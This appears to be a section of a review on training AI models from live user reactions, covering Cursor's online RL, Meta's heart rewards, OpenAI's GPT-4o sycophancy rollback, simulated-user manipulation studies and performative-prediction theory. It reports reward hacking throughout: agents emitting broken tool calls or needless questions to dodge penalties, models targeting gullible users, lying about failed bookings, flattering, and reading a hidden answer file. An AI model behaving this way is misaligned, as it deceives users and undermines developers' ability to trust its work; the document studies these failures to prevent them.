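- **What the user writes next.** In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for "yes" or "no" only, gets a whole sentence and complains. The method shows the model that complaint and recalculates how likely each word of the original answer would have been. Training reinforces the words that become more likely and discourages the others, so one complaint corrects the answer word by word.
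- **What the user leaves in place.** Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, describe a code completion system at Tencent Cloud. It notes the text before and after the cursor, waits until the user has moved on, and treats whatever now fills the gap as the right answer. A second language model trims this to what the user needed at the time. The share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.
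- **How long the user waits.** Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing SWE-Check*, measured how soon colleagues switched away from an early version of a bug-finding agent. They turned the result into a penalty that grows with the share of users who would already have left.

Each of these inferences can be wrong. The code that fills the gap may include a suggestion the user accepted without much thought, in which case the model is learning from its own output. Waiting times show when people lose patience, but not whether the bugs were real. When Feng and colleagues trained for speed and bug-finding together from the start, the model tended to become fast and shallow, so they trained it to find bugs first and added the penalty for slowness later. Written reactions are no more reliable. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, extracted them from two large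 collections of real chats. Using what users had said, as well as whether they were pleased, improved a model on short questions but not on long, complex ones.

According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), developers of coding agents still mostly extract such signals from old logs. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, is an exception.

### Accepted and ignored suggestions

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they train it without a reward model. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

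$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The training method needs strictly on-policy data, so Cursor has to deploy each new version before it can take the next step. Deploying a version and collecting its data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

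The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users given the same opportunities would have accepted about as many suggestions as before. The new model mainly left out suggestions that users would have ignored.

Developers also have to define what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this loop that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes other edits or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. Training therefore treats a good suggestion as rejected if a programmer spends eleven seconds checking it.

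### A new checkpoint every five hours

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar loop for Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. These reproduce the computer well, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate. Cursor's loop uses the real person:

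1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, meaning the current saved version of the model.
2. Cursor's software turns these interactions, which amount to billions of words and word fragments, into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The new checkpoint goes through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check that it has not become worse at something.
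5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint, and users' responses to it supply the data for the next cycle.

A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day, and nearly all the training data are on-policy. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of interactions.

Cursor ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different users. With the improved Composer 1.5, the agent's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency (the time users wait) fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are close to what the training rewards, so they are good evidence that the loop optimises users' reactions but weaker evidence that the code is better.

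### Two ways to avoid a bad mark

Composer acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file or run a command. At first, Cursor discarded any training example with a broken call. Composer learned to produce broken calls when it was likely to fail a task, because discarded failures carried no penalty. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, failure earns −1, and the agent has a 20% chance of success. Trying earns −0.6 on average, so a broken call, which earns nothing, is the better choice. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

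In the second failure, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants such questions when an instruction is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward made it worthwhile to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. The engineers noticed the fall in their monitoring and changed the reward function.

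Both failures come from an outcome that earns zero reward, which is also what Tab earns when it shows no suggestion. Zero is about right for Tab, because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing. But a programmer who asks an agent to fix something and gets a broken call or a needless question is worse off. Anyone building such a loop should list the ways an interaction can end with zero reward and check what the user got in each.

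Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking (raising the reward without doing the job better) is a greater risk in live training but harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users "trying to get things done are less forgiving", so each attempt becomes a kind of bug report. Their examples support this only in part. Users presumably disliked the broken calls, but the training process discarded that evidence. In the second case, the engineers learned of the problem from a falling edit rate. The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want.

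### Hearts and goodbyes

Han and colleagues tested what happens when the reward captures something users like but don't always want. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which of the chatbot's messages would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. However, Meta had not trained any of those versions directly to earn hearts.

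They then trained three versions using rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. The versions differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, and each received at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

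People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the one with the higher weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a person who was still typing. The reward model still predicted correctly that hearts would increase, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The 28% gain amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, and the signal doesn't show whether users welcomed the change in the 99,872 messages that got no heart.

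Another Meta team had similar trouble with the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, and concluded that neither was suitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning. Users tend to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the predictor favours long answers over questions. They also give one at the end of a conversation, where flattery and farewells are common. How often people react depends on the topic, and a reaction may be about an earlier message. The team used the predictions only to help rank candidate answers for the training data, and relied on comparisons by trained annotators for the main reward.

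That reward failed too, in the twelfth of the team's fifteen versions. The reward model preferred the new version to the previous one in 70.7% of comparisons on conversations from real users, above the usual 50–65%, but in only 43.7% on conversations from internal testers. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two rates, as a sign of overoptimisation.

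The live test caught the mistake because it measured engagement, which the team wanted to increase. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement. Engagement does not measure whether people benefit from spending more time with a character, so a version that kept lonely users talking when they needed sleep could pass the same test.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

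The best-known failure of this kind happened in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to the GPT-4o model that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its chat models against several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each "may have played a part" in the sycophancy when combined. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably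 amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI did not say that the thumbs data alone caused the problem, and it reported no experiment separating the effect of that data from the effects of the other changes.

Offline tests of the update generally looked good, and in an A/B test the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company launched the update on the basis of the favourable numbers, despite the testers' impressions.

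The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before deployment and block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

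The A/B test was a weak check on this reward because OpenAI also uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in its A/B tests. Users' approval both trained the model and helped to judge it, so a fault that users like raises both the reward and the test score. The expert testers were useful because their judgment did not come from users' approval.

### Training against users who can be manipulated

Five months before that update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown in simulation how much worse the result could be. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained language model. In each round, it talked with simulated users, and other language models supplied the users' ratings. The researchers then trained it using the best-rated conversations as good examples and the worst-rated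 as bad ones. They used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because it needs only a good or bad label for each conversation.

The researchers built four settings in which a user might reward the wrong thing:

| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
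| Booking a trip | Good news, although the booking tool has failed out of sight | To claim success, or to discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky act | A conversation after an act that felt good at the time | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models, including one about three times the size of the original model.

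In these first runs, every user was "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. That is implausible for therapy, so the researchers repeated the therapy runs with a mixed population. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions, even if those didn't call them gullible, and to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else sensible advice. The average rating would have gone up, and a developer who read 500 random conversations would find about ten with gameable users and 490 that looked fine.

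Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data had little effect, even when they made up 75% of it. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped, but none of the four versions was best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the worst behaviour, but the model still learned to be harmful from borderline conversations that got through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model began asking users whether they really wanted to travel, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

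Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the harm, and when 2% of users were gameable, the scores matched those of the original model. Adding safety data improved some scores without making the therapy model much safer, so a developer who relied on the scores could be misled.

The experiments used simulated users, and the researchers chose what those users would reward. The results show that a model trained with a fairly simple method can find gameable people if they exist and if something in the conversation identifies them. They don't show how many real people are gameable. This is a particular risk with user feedback because users reveal a lot about themselves, whereas paid annotators are usually anonymous to the model. The model can also exploit preferences that people already have, without needing to change them as in the theoretical cases of Carroll and colleagues.

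### Thanks for work that nobody checked

The booking setting isolates one reason feedback can be gameable, which is that users can't see everything the agent does. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested how this affects a feedback loop over weeks. Small language models served simulated customers by day and trained each night on the conversations in which a separate, frozen model judged the customer satisfied.

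The first setting was an online shop whose customers knew whether they had got the right product. One version of the judge counted polite messages such as "thank you so much for trying" as success, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night. A stricter version first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs came close to a model trained on true outcomes. They then declined, for reasons that are still unclear, although nearly all their training examples were real successes.

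The second setting was customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Customers could not see the database that held the results. They thanked the agent sincerely, and the judge interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations the judge chose for training were failures. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate on test tasks fell from 23% to 4%.

Bad feedback explains only part of that fall, because a model trained on true outcomes also declined, from 23% to 13%. The difference was clearest on airline tasks, where the model trained on true outcomes ended at 35% and the one trained on thanks at 2%. In a check before training, airline customers clearly approved after 30% of failed tasks but only 6% of successful ones, perhaps because the right answer was sometimes to refuse a request, so their thanks were evidence that the agent had failed. Interpreting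 reactions more accurately cannot recover information the customer never had. The study used three runs per condition and no real people, so the exact figures matter less than the mechanism.

### When users expose a fault and when they reward it

Cursor's argument and OpenAI's experience are compatible, because the faults differ in whether users can see the harm and how soon:

| Fault | When the user can see the harm | What the feedback records |
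|---|---|---|
| A wrong code suggestion | At once | A rejection |
| An edit that breaks the program | When the program next runs | A complaint or a deleted edit, if the system is still watching |
| An edit with a hidden security flaw | Months later, or never | An edit that persisted |
| A booking that was never made | On the day of travel | Thanks |
| Flattery | After many conversations, if at all | A thumbs-up |

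Cursor's argument holds for the first row and usually for the second. Programmers have their own task to finish, and a program that won't run exposes bad work however pleasant the agent was. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If harm appears after the reward has been recorded, the edit still counts as a success in live training, and running the loop faster won't change that. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks and so get feedback less often, but they think the feedback will be more informative because users will judge a finished result. That should help with faults that show up in the result, but not with those that appear months later.

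Flattery is different because the user sees every word of it, though they may not realize that it does harm. A single flattering answer can deserve a thumbs-up from the user's point of view, even if a month of such answers leads to a bad decision.

Still, users helped to expose the fault in the GPT-4o update within days, and their feedback was part of the evidence that led OpenAI to withdraw it. Users in the A/B test had approved of the update, which helped get it launched, and OpenAI doesn't explain why the later reaction was so different. Far more people were using the model after launch, and praise may also become tiresome with repetition. Cursor is right that real users can reveal a fault, but they may do so only after release, and through complaints that the reward doesn't include.

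The repair company would face the same problem if it trained its scheduling agent on customers' ratings at the end of each visit. Suppose short visits leave time only for a quick patch. They satisfy 90% of customers at the door, but 20% have to call again within three months. Longer visits allow a proper repair but take up the customer's morning, so only 80% are satisfied at the door, and 5% call again. An agent trained on the ratings will schedule short visits. If each satisfied customer adds one point and each repeat call subtracts one, long visits score higher, averaging 0.75 points to 0.70.

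However, the company retrains every week, and it won't have a complete three-month record for any visit until about the thirteenth round. By then the agent may have stopped scheduling long visits, leaving few to compare. The company could estimate repeat calls from its older records, or leave each visit out of training until its three months are over. Waiting won't help with faults that customers never discover, such as an unnecessary replacement of a part, so the company has to send someone to inspect a sample of the repairs.

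## Choosing how fast each part of the loop updates

The repair company retrains its agent every week but needs three months to learn whether a repair has lasted. The parts of any such loop run at different speeds. The designer sets some of these speeds and can only allow for the others.

| What changes | How long a change takes | What carries it forward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's behaviour within a session | Seconds to hours | The text and notes the agent keeps |
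| The policy | Hours to days | The policy's parameters |
| The reward model | A week | The record of reactions |
| The dispatcher's habits and standards | Weeks to years | Memory and routine |

These loops are nested. Many sessions take place under one policy, many steps of policy training take place under one reward model, and many reward models are replaced in the time a dispatcher takes to get used to something. This order isn't fixed. Cursor deploys a new policy about every five hours, and Asghari and colleagues updated the policy and the reward model at the same pace. People can also change faster than the table suggests, as when Anthropic's testers became worse at refusing dangerous commands within a single session.

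### Feedback within a session

An agent built on a language model can adapt without any training, because its input includes the earlier part of the session. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested whether this is enough to produce reward hacking. They used one model as both an author, which revised college application essays, and a judge, which gave comments and scores from 1 to 10 against a written rubric. They began with 23 real essays, ran five rounds of revision, and then hired 23 people to score the results against the same rubric. Three people graded each essay, and nobody saw two versions of the same one.

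With GPT-3.5 as both author and judge, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. A second copy of the judge, given each essay without the surrounding conversation, produced scores close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the conversation and not from a general tendency of the model to score too high. The inflation appeared when author and judge were given the same number of earlier drafts, and it grew when that number went from one to three. When they were given different numbers of drafts, the gap between judge and human scores was no longer statistically significant. Grammar and punctuation were the only part of the rubric on which human and judge scores both improved steadily.

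GPT-4 had a milder form of the problem, but more recent evidence suggests that better models may not outgrow it. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, programming problems in which the correct answers of two tests had been swapped, and reported one failed test after each attempt. All six ended with worse programs than they started with. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse from turn to turn, although it kept improving when the tests were right. Most of the models rarely wrote the wrong answer directly into the program. More often they reinterpreted the problem until the faulty test seemed to make sense, which is harder for a reviewer to spot.

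A slower loop can make this faster one more fragile. When Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make two small models better at repairing their programs, such errors rose from 61 to 196 in one model and from 229 to 855 in the other. Including faulty tests in the training data reduced them to 119 and 85. The second model then did slightly worse on a separate set of problems, apparently because it had become more cautious about following feedback in general.

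Memory that lasts beyond one task gives the fast loop more time to run. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with full memory of earlier games and the answer in a hidden file. Two of the five models never cheated. The others often needed several games to find the file, but a model that had read it once almost always read it again. The behavior reinforced itself without any change to the model's parameters. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) reports a milder effect, in which retained experience saved agents from repeating their exploration but also encouraged them to skip checks that the current task needed. Adding reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can verify preserved the benefit and restored some of the checking.

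Suppose the scheduling agent keeps a note that tight schedules usually get approved on Fridays. That note closes the loop between agent and dispatcher even if the company never retrains anything, so freezing the policy doesn't stop drift. The company should log these notes with the proposals they influenced and clear them periodically. It can also have someone who hasn't followed the day's exchanges score the final schedule, as the second copy of the judge did with the essays.

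### Letting one learner settle first

Two learners that keep adjusting to each other are hard to analyse. The usual simplification is to make one of them much slower, a method called two-timescale learning. Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, write the general form as

$$v_{n+1} = v_n + a_n\,H(v_n, w_n, \xi_{n+1})$$

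$$w_{n+1} = w_n + b_n\,G(v_n, w_n, \xi_{n+1})$$

Here $v$ stands for the fast learner's parameters and $w$ for the slow learner's. $H$ and $G$ are the corrections that the latest data suggest, $\xi$ is the randomness in those data, and $a_n$ and $b_n$ are the step sizes. The condition that separates the timescales is

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{b_n}{a_n} = 0$$

For example, the fast learner could use steps of $1/n^{0.6}$ and the slow one steps of $1/n$. After 100 updates the slow learner's steps are 16% as large as the fast learner's, and after 10,000 updates they are 2.5% as large.

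The slow learner hardly moves while the fast one settles, so the fast learner approaches the value that would be right if $w$ were constant. Over a longer period, the fast learner stays close to that value as $w$ changes, so an analyst can substitute the value into the second equation and study the slow learner alone. If each of these simpler problems has one resting point that it reaches from any starting point, the two learners converge when run together.

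Mahadevan and colleagues credit Vivek Borkar with the original 1997 proof, which assumed that the noise in each update was independent of the last and that the parameters stayed within bounds. They prove that the parameters stay bounded and converge even when each observation depends on the one before. An agent's experience is like that, since today's schedule starts from wherever yesterday's left the technicians. However, they apply the result to an algorithm that estimates values with a linear formula. We can't assume that a neural network has a single resting point, so for most preference learners the theorem can guide design but doesn't guarantee convergence.

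The designer also has to decide whether the policy or the reward model should learn faster. At the repair company the policy is faster, since the reward model stays frozen while the policy trains. A complete separation of timescales then encourages overoptimisation, because the policy has time to converge on behaviour that exploits the reward model's errors. If the reward model were faster, the policy would take a small step and then wait until the reward model had learned from people's reactions to the new behaviour. This is safer but needs a steady supply of new human judgments.

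*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer that updates at an intermediate speed. While the policy trains, a language model periodically reads its outputs, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour, and writes penalties for them. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward model's score but eventually lowered results on outside benchmarks. With the penalties, training could continue longer and the final results were better.

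Step sizes can also shrink without anyone choosing to shrink them. This happens when each round refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, as in the online procedure in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If every week contributes the same amount of data, the fiftieth week makes up only 2% of the total, so the reward model changes more slowly over time. If a company keeps only the last ten weeks, each new week makes up 10%. Using all the data makes the reward model steadier but slower to follow a real change. If the dispatcher's needs change permanently at the end of the first year, the new judgments will make up only half of the data by the end of the second.

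### When repeated retraining converges

Making one learner slower helps the two learners adjust to each other, but people's reactions may also shift with every new version. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied models that change the data they later learn from. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. Retraining then means finding the model that would have done best on the data that the last model produced:

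$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, a measure of the model's error on a data point $z$. A performatively stable model is one that this step leaves unchanged.

Whether retraining reaches such a model depends on three numbers. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is the furthest that the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how much a shift in the data can change the slope of the loss. The strong convexity $\gamma$ says how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, if

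$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Changing the model by one unit moves the data by at most $\varepsilon$, which changes the slope of the loss by at most $\varepsilon\beta$. The steeper the sides of the loss, the less this moves its lowest point, and the limit is $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. When that ratio is below 1, each reaction is smaller than the change that caused it. At a ratio of 0.5, seven rounds bring the model within 1% of its original distance from the stable point. At 0.9, this can take 44 rounds.

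Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. For example, a model might predict a number between 0 and 1 in a world where the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining gives 1, then 0, then 1 again, and no stable model exists. Perdomo and colleagues found examples of failure for each condition they removed, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) repeats that the guarantee requires all of them. A neural network's loss is generally not strongly convex in its parameters, so the useful part of the theorem for the repair company is the quantity it identifies, which is how much people's reactions change when the agent changes.

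A stable model need not be the best one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In one version, a forecast of $\tfrac12 + \theta$ for heads makes the true probability $\tfrac12 + \mu + \varepsilon\theta$. Retraining settles at $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, while the lowest average squared error comes at $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ both equal to 0.2, the stable forecast is 75%, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The best forecast is 83%, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. Its average squared error is 0.183, against 0.188 for the stable forecast, because it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

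In general, the distance between the stable and the optimal model is at most proportional to $\varepsilon/\gamma$, so the difference hardly matters when people react weakly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives conditions under which a designer can search for the optimum directly, including a sensitivity below $\gamma/2\beta$, half the limit for retraining.

Updating a model and deploying it are separate decisions, because only deployment changes how people react. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares deploying after every update with making many updates between deployments. Both methods converge under the conditions above. In the paper's simulations, immediate deployment generally worked better when the model had little effect on the data, and waiting worked better when the effect was large. The repair company could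 therefore train every night and deploy once a month if it found that the dispatcher's standards shifted strongly with the agent's behavior.

### When the policy changes its surroundings

A prediction model handles cases one at a time, but an agent's actions also affect which situations it faces next. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) studies a setting where the deployed policy can change both the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one situation to another. The paper defines a policy as stable if no other policy would earn more under the rewards and probabilities that result from deploying it.

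Their example has one situation and two actions. If the policy takes action $a$ with probability $\theta$, then $a$ earns $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon\theta$ and the other action, $b$, earns $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon\theta$. For repairs, $a$ could be a quick patch and $b$ a full repair, which customers appreciate more when patches are common. Always doing full repairs is stable and earns 0.5 per visit. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, patching a quarter of the jobs earns 0.55 for each full repair and 0.45 for each patch, an average of 0.525. But retraining treats those ratings as fixed, and because full repairs earn more, the policy goes back to always doing full repairs.

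Mandal and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the objective includes a strong enough penalty on concentrating behaviour in a few situations and actions. The penalty makes the best policy less sensitive to small changes in reward, much as strong convexity does for a prediction model. The strength that the theorem requires is

$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r + 5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

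where $S$ is the number of situations, $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ are the sensitivities of the rewards and the transitions, and $\gamma$ is now the discount on future reward. With ten situations, a discount of 0.9 and sensitivities of only 0.01, $\lambda$ must be above about two million. Rewards between 0 and 1 add up to at most 10 at that discount, so the penalty would swamp them. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and weaker penalties may work in practice. It shows that regularisation can stabilise the loop without telling an engineer how much to use.

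#### People who adapt gradually

These results assume that the surroundings respond fully as soon as a new policy is deployed. A dispatcher is more likely to adjust existing habits over months. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let people's response depend on their current state as well as on the deployed model, an approach that also covers groups that adapt at different rates. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, did the same for agents. They assume that the change is gradual and do not measure it in real users.

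Rank and colleagues compare three schedules. Repeated retraining updates the policy in every round. Delayed retraining keeps the policy fixed for several rounds so the environment can settle, then updates it. Their own method also waits, but it learns from data collected throughout the waiting period, so each update uses more data. In their simulations, it converged significantly faster than the other two.

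Retraining takes longer when the surroundings depend more on their own past. In the bound for repeated retraining, the number of rounds is proportional to $1/\ln(2/(1+\varepsilon))$, where $\varepsilon$ here measures that dependence. Raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the bound 5.6 times as large. A dispatcher with firm habits slows retraining because each weekly batch of reactions gives less information about where those habits will end up.

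*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) makes no assumption about how reactions depend on the history of deployed models, but it aims for a weaker kind of stability. It requires only that no single fixed model would have done better on the data that the whole sequence of models produced. A company could meet that standard even if the dispatcher's preferences drifted a long way, because the comparison uses the drifted data.

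#### Reaching the optimal policy

Repeated retraining stops at a stable policy, which may not be the optimal one, because each round treats the surroundings as fixed. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first method that provably reaches the optimal policy in a number of evaluations that grows only polynomially with the required precision. At each step, the method makes pairs of small, opposite changes to the policy, evaluates each changed policy in the surroundings it would produce, and moves towards the changes that raised the total reward. The guarantee requires that the surroundings respond smoothly, every situation comes up often enough, and regularisation outweighs the policy's influence on its surroundings.

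The method outperformed repeated retraining in simulation, but it would be slow at the repair company. Halving the permitted error multiplies the number of evaluations by about 16, and each evaluation requires deploying a policy and waiting for people to respond. Running ten pairs of evaluations at each of 100 steps would take 2,000 deployments, or 38 years at one a week.

The optimum may also be undesirable, because a performatively optimal policy gets credit for changing its surroundings, which here include the people who supply the reward. In the repair version of the example, it gives a quarter of the customers worse service so that the others will rate theirs more highly. If the reward comes from the dispatcher's reactions, the method would favor policies that make the dispatcher easier to please, the incentive Carroll and colleagues warn about. The method is suitable only where the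 reward measures something that changes in people's preferences cannot inflate.

### Two numbers that follow each other

A loop with only two numbers is enough to show what slower updates can and cannot fix. Let $x$ be the minutes that the scheduling agent adds to a standard half-hour gap between visits, and let $m$ be the reward model's estimate of what the dispatcher wants added. Left alone, the dispatcher would want $u$ extra minutes. Seeing the agent's schedules shifts that wish by $k$ minutes for every minute the agent adds, so the dispatcher's judgments point to $u + kx$. In each round, both learners move a share $\alpha$ of the way to their targets:

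$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,(m_t - x_t)$$

$$m_{t+1} = m_t + \alpha\,(u + k x_t - m_t)$$

The loop is at rest when $x = m = u + kx$, which gives

$$x = \frac{u}{1-k}$$

This has the same form as the stable forecast for the coin. If $k$ is positive, the dispatcher gets used to whatever the agent does and asks for more of it. If $k$ is negative, the dispatcher reacts against it. In the table, $u = 10$ and both learners start at zero.

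| $k$ | Resting point | With $\alpha = 1$ | With $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5 | Settles | Settles more slowly |
| 0.5 | 20 | Settles | Settles more slowly |
| 1 | None | Rises 10 minutes every two rounds | Rises about half a minute a round |
| 1.2 | None it can reach | Passes 30 extra minutes in round 6 | Passes 30 extra minutes in round 55 |
| −1.2 | 4.5 | Swings more and more widely | Settles after a small overshoot |

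With $k = 0.2$, the agent ends up adding 25% more than the dispatcher would have wanted without its influence, and with $k = 0.5$ it adds 100% more. In both cases the loop appears to be working well, because the policy and the reward model match what the dispatcher now wants.

At $k = -1.2$ and $\alpha = 1$, every correction is larger than the error that caused it. Measured at two-round intervals, the extra gap goes from 0 to 10 minutes, then to −2, 12.4 and −4.9. By round 24 the formula gives a gap of less than zero. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the learners have moved only part of the way by the time the dispatcher's judgment changes direction. The extra gap rises to 4.9 minutes around round 26 and then settles at 4.5.

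Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe this kind of feedback in traffic prediction. If an app predicts a quick journey, more drivers take that route and slow it down. Suppose rain would add 12 minutes to a trip, but each minute of delay in the forecast keeps enough drivers away to cut the actual delay by half a minute. A forecast of 12 extra minutes would then be followed by a delay of 6, and a forecast of 6 by a delay of 9. Only a forecast of 8 minutes would come true. In their example, this stable forecast is also the optimal one.

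The two learners need not move at the same speed. If the policy moves a share $\alpha_x$ each round and the reward model a share $\alpha_m$, neither above 1, the loop settles exactly when

$$k < 1 \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - k < \frac{1}{\alpha_x} + \frac{1}{\alpha_m}$$

If both shares are 1, $k$ has to lie between −1 and 1. This is Perdomo and colleagues' condition for a squared error, where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal and the sensitivity is $|k|$. If the policy moves the whole way but the reward model moves only a tenth of the way, $k$ can lie anywhere between −10 and 1. Slowing one learner is therefore enough to handle severe over-correction.

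The condition $k < 1$ doesn't depend on the update speeds. If the dispatcher's wishes rise by a minute or more for every minute that the agent adds, the loop runs away however slowly the company updates it. This fits the finding of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues that gradient descent can fail for every choice of step sizes once $\varepsilon$ reaches $\gamma/\beta$. The resting point doesn't depend on the speeds either, so slow updates don't prevent the doubling at $k = 0.5$. The speeds can matter when the people in the loop plan ahead to influence the model, as Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues show in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021).

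#### What slow updates gain and cost

Slow updates leave more time to notice a runaway. Suppose $k = 1.2$ and a manager checks the schedules after 13 weekly rounds. With $\alpha = 1$, the agent is adding 99 minutes to every gap by then, which is an obvious fault. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it is adding only 4, and the company can still correct it easily. But the dispatcher wanted 10 minutes from the start, so until round 24 the runaway looks like an agent gradually learning the job. To recognize the runaway before then, the manager would have to notice that the estimate $m$ keeps moving away as $x$ approaches it.

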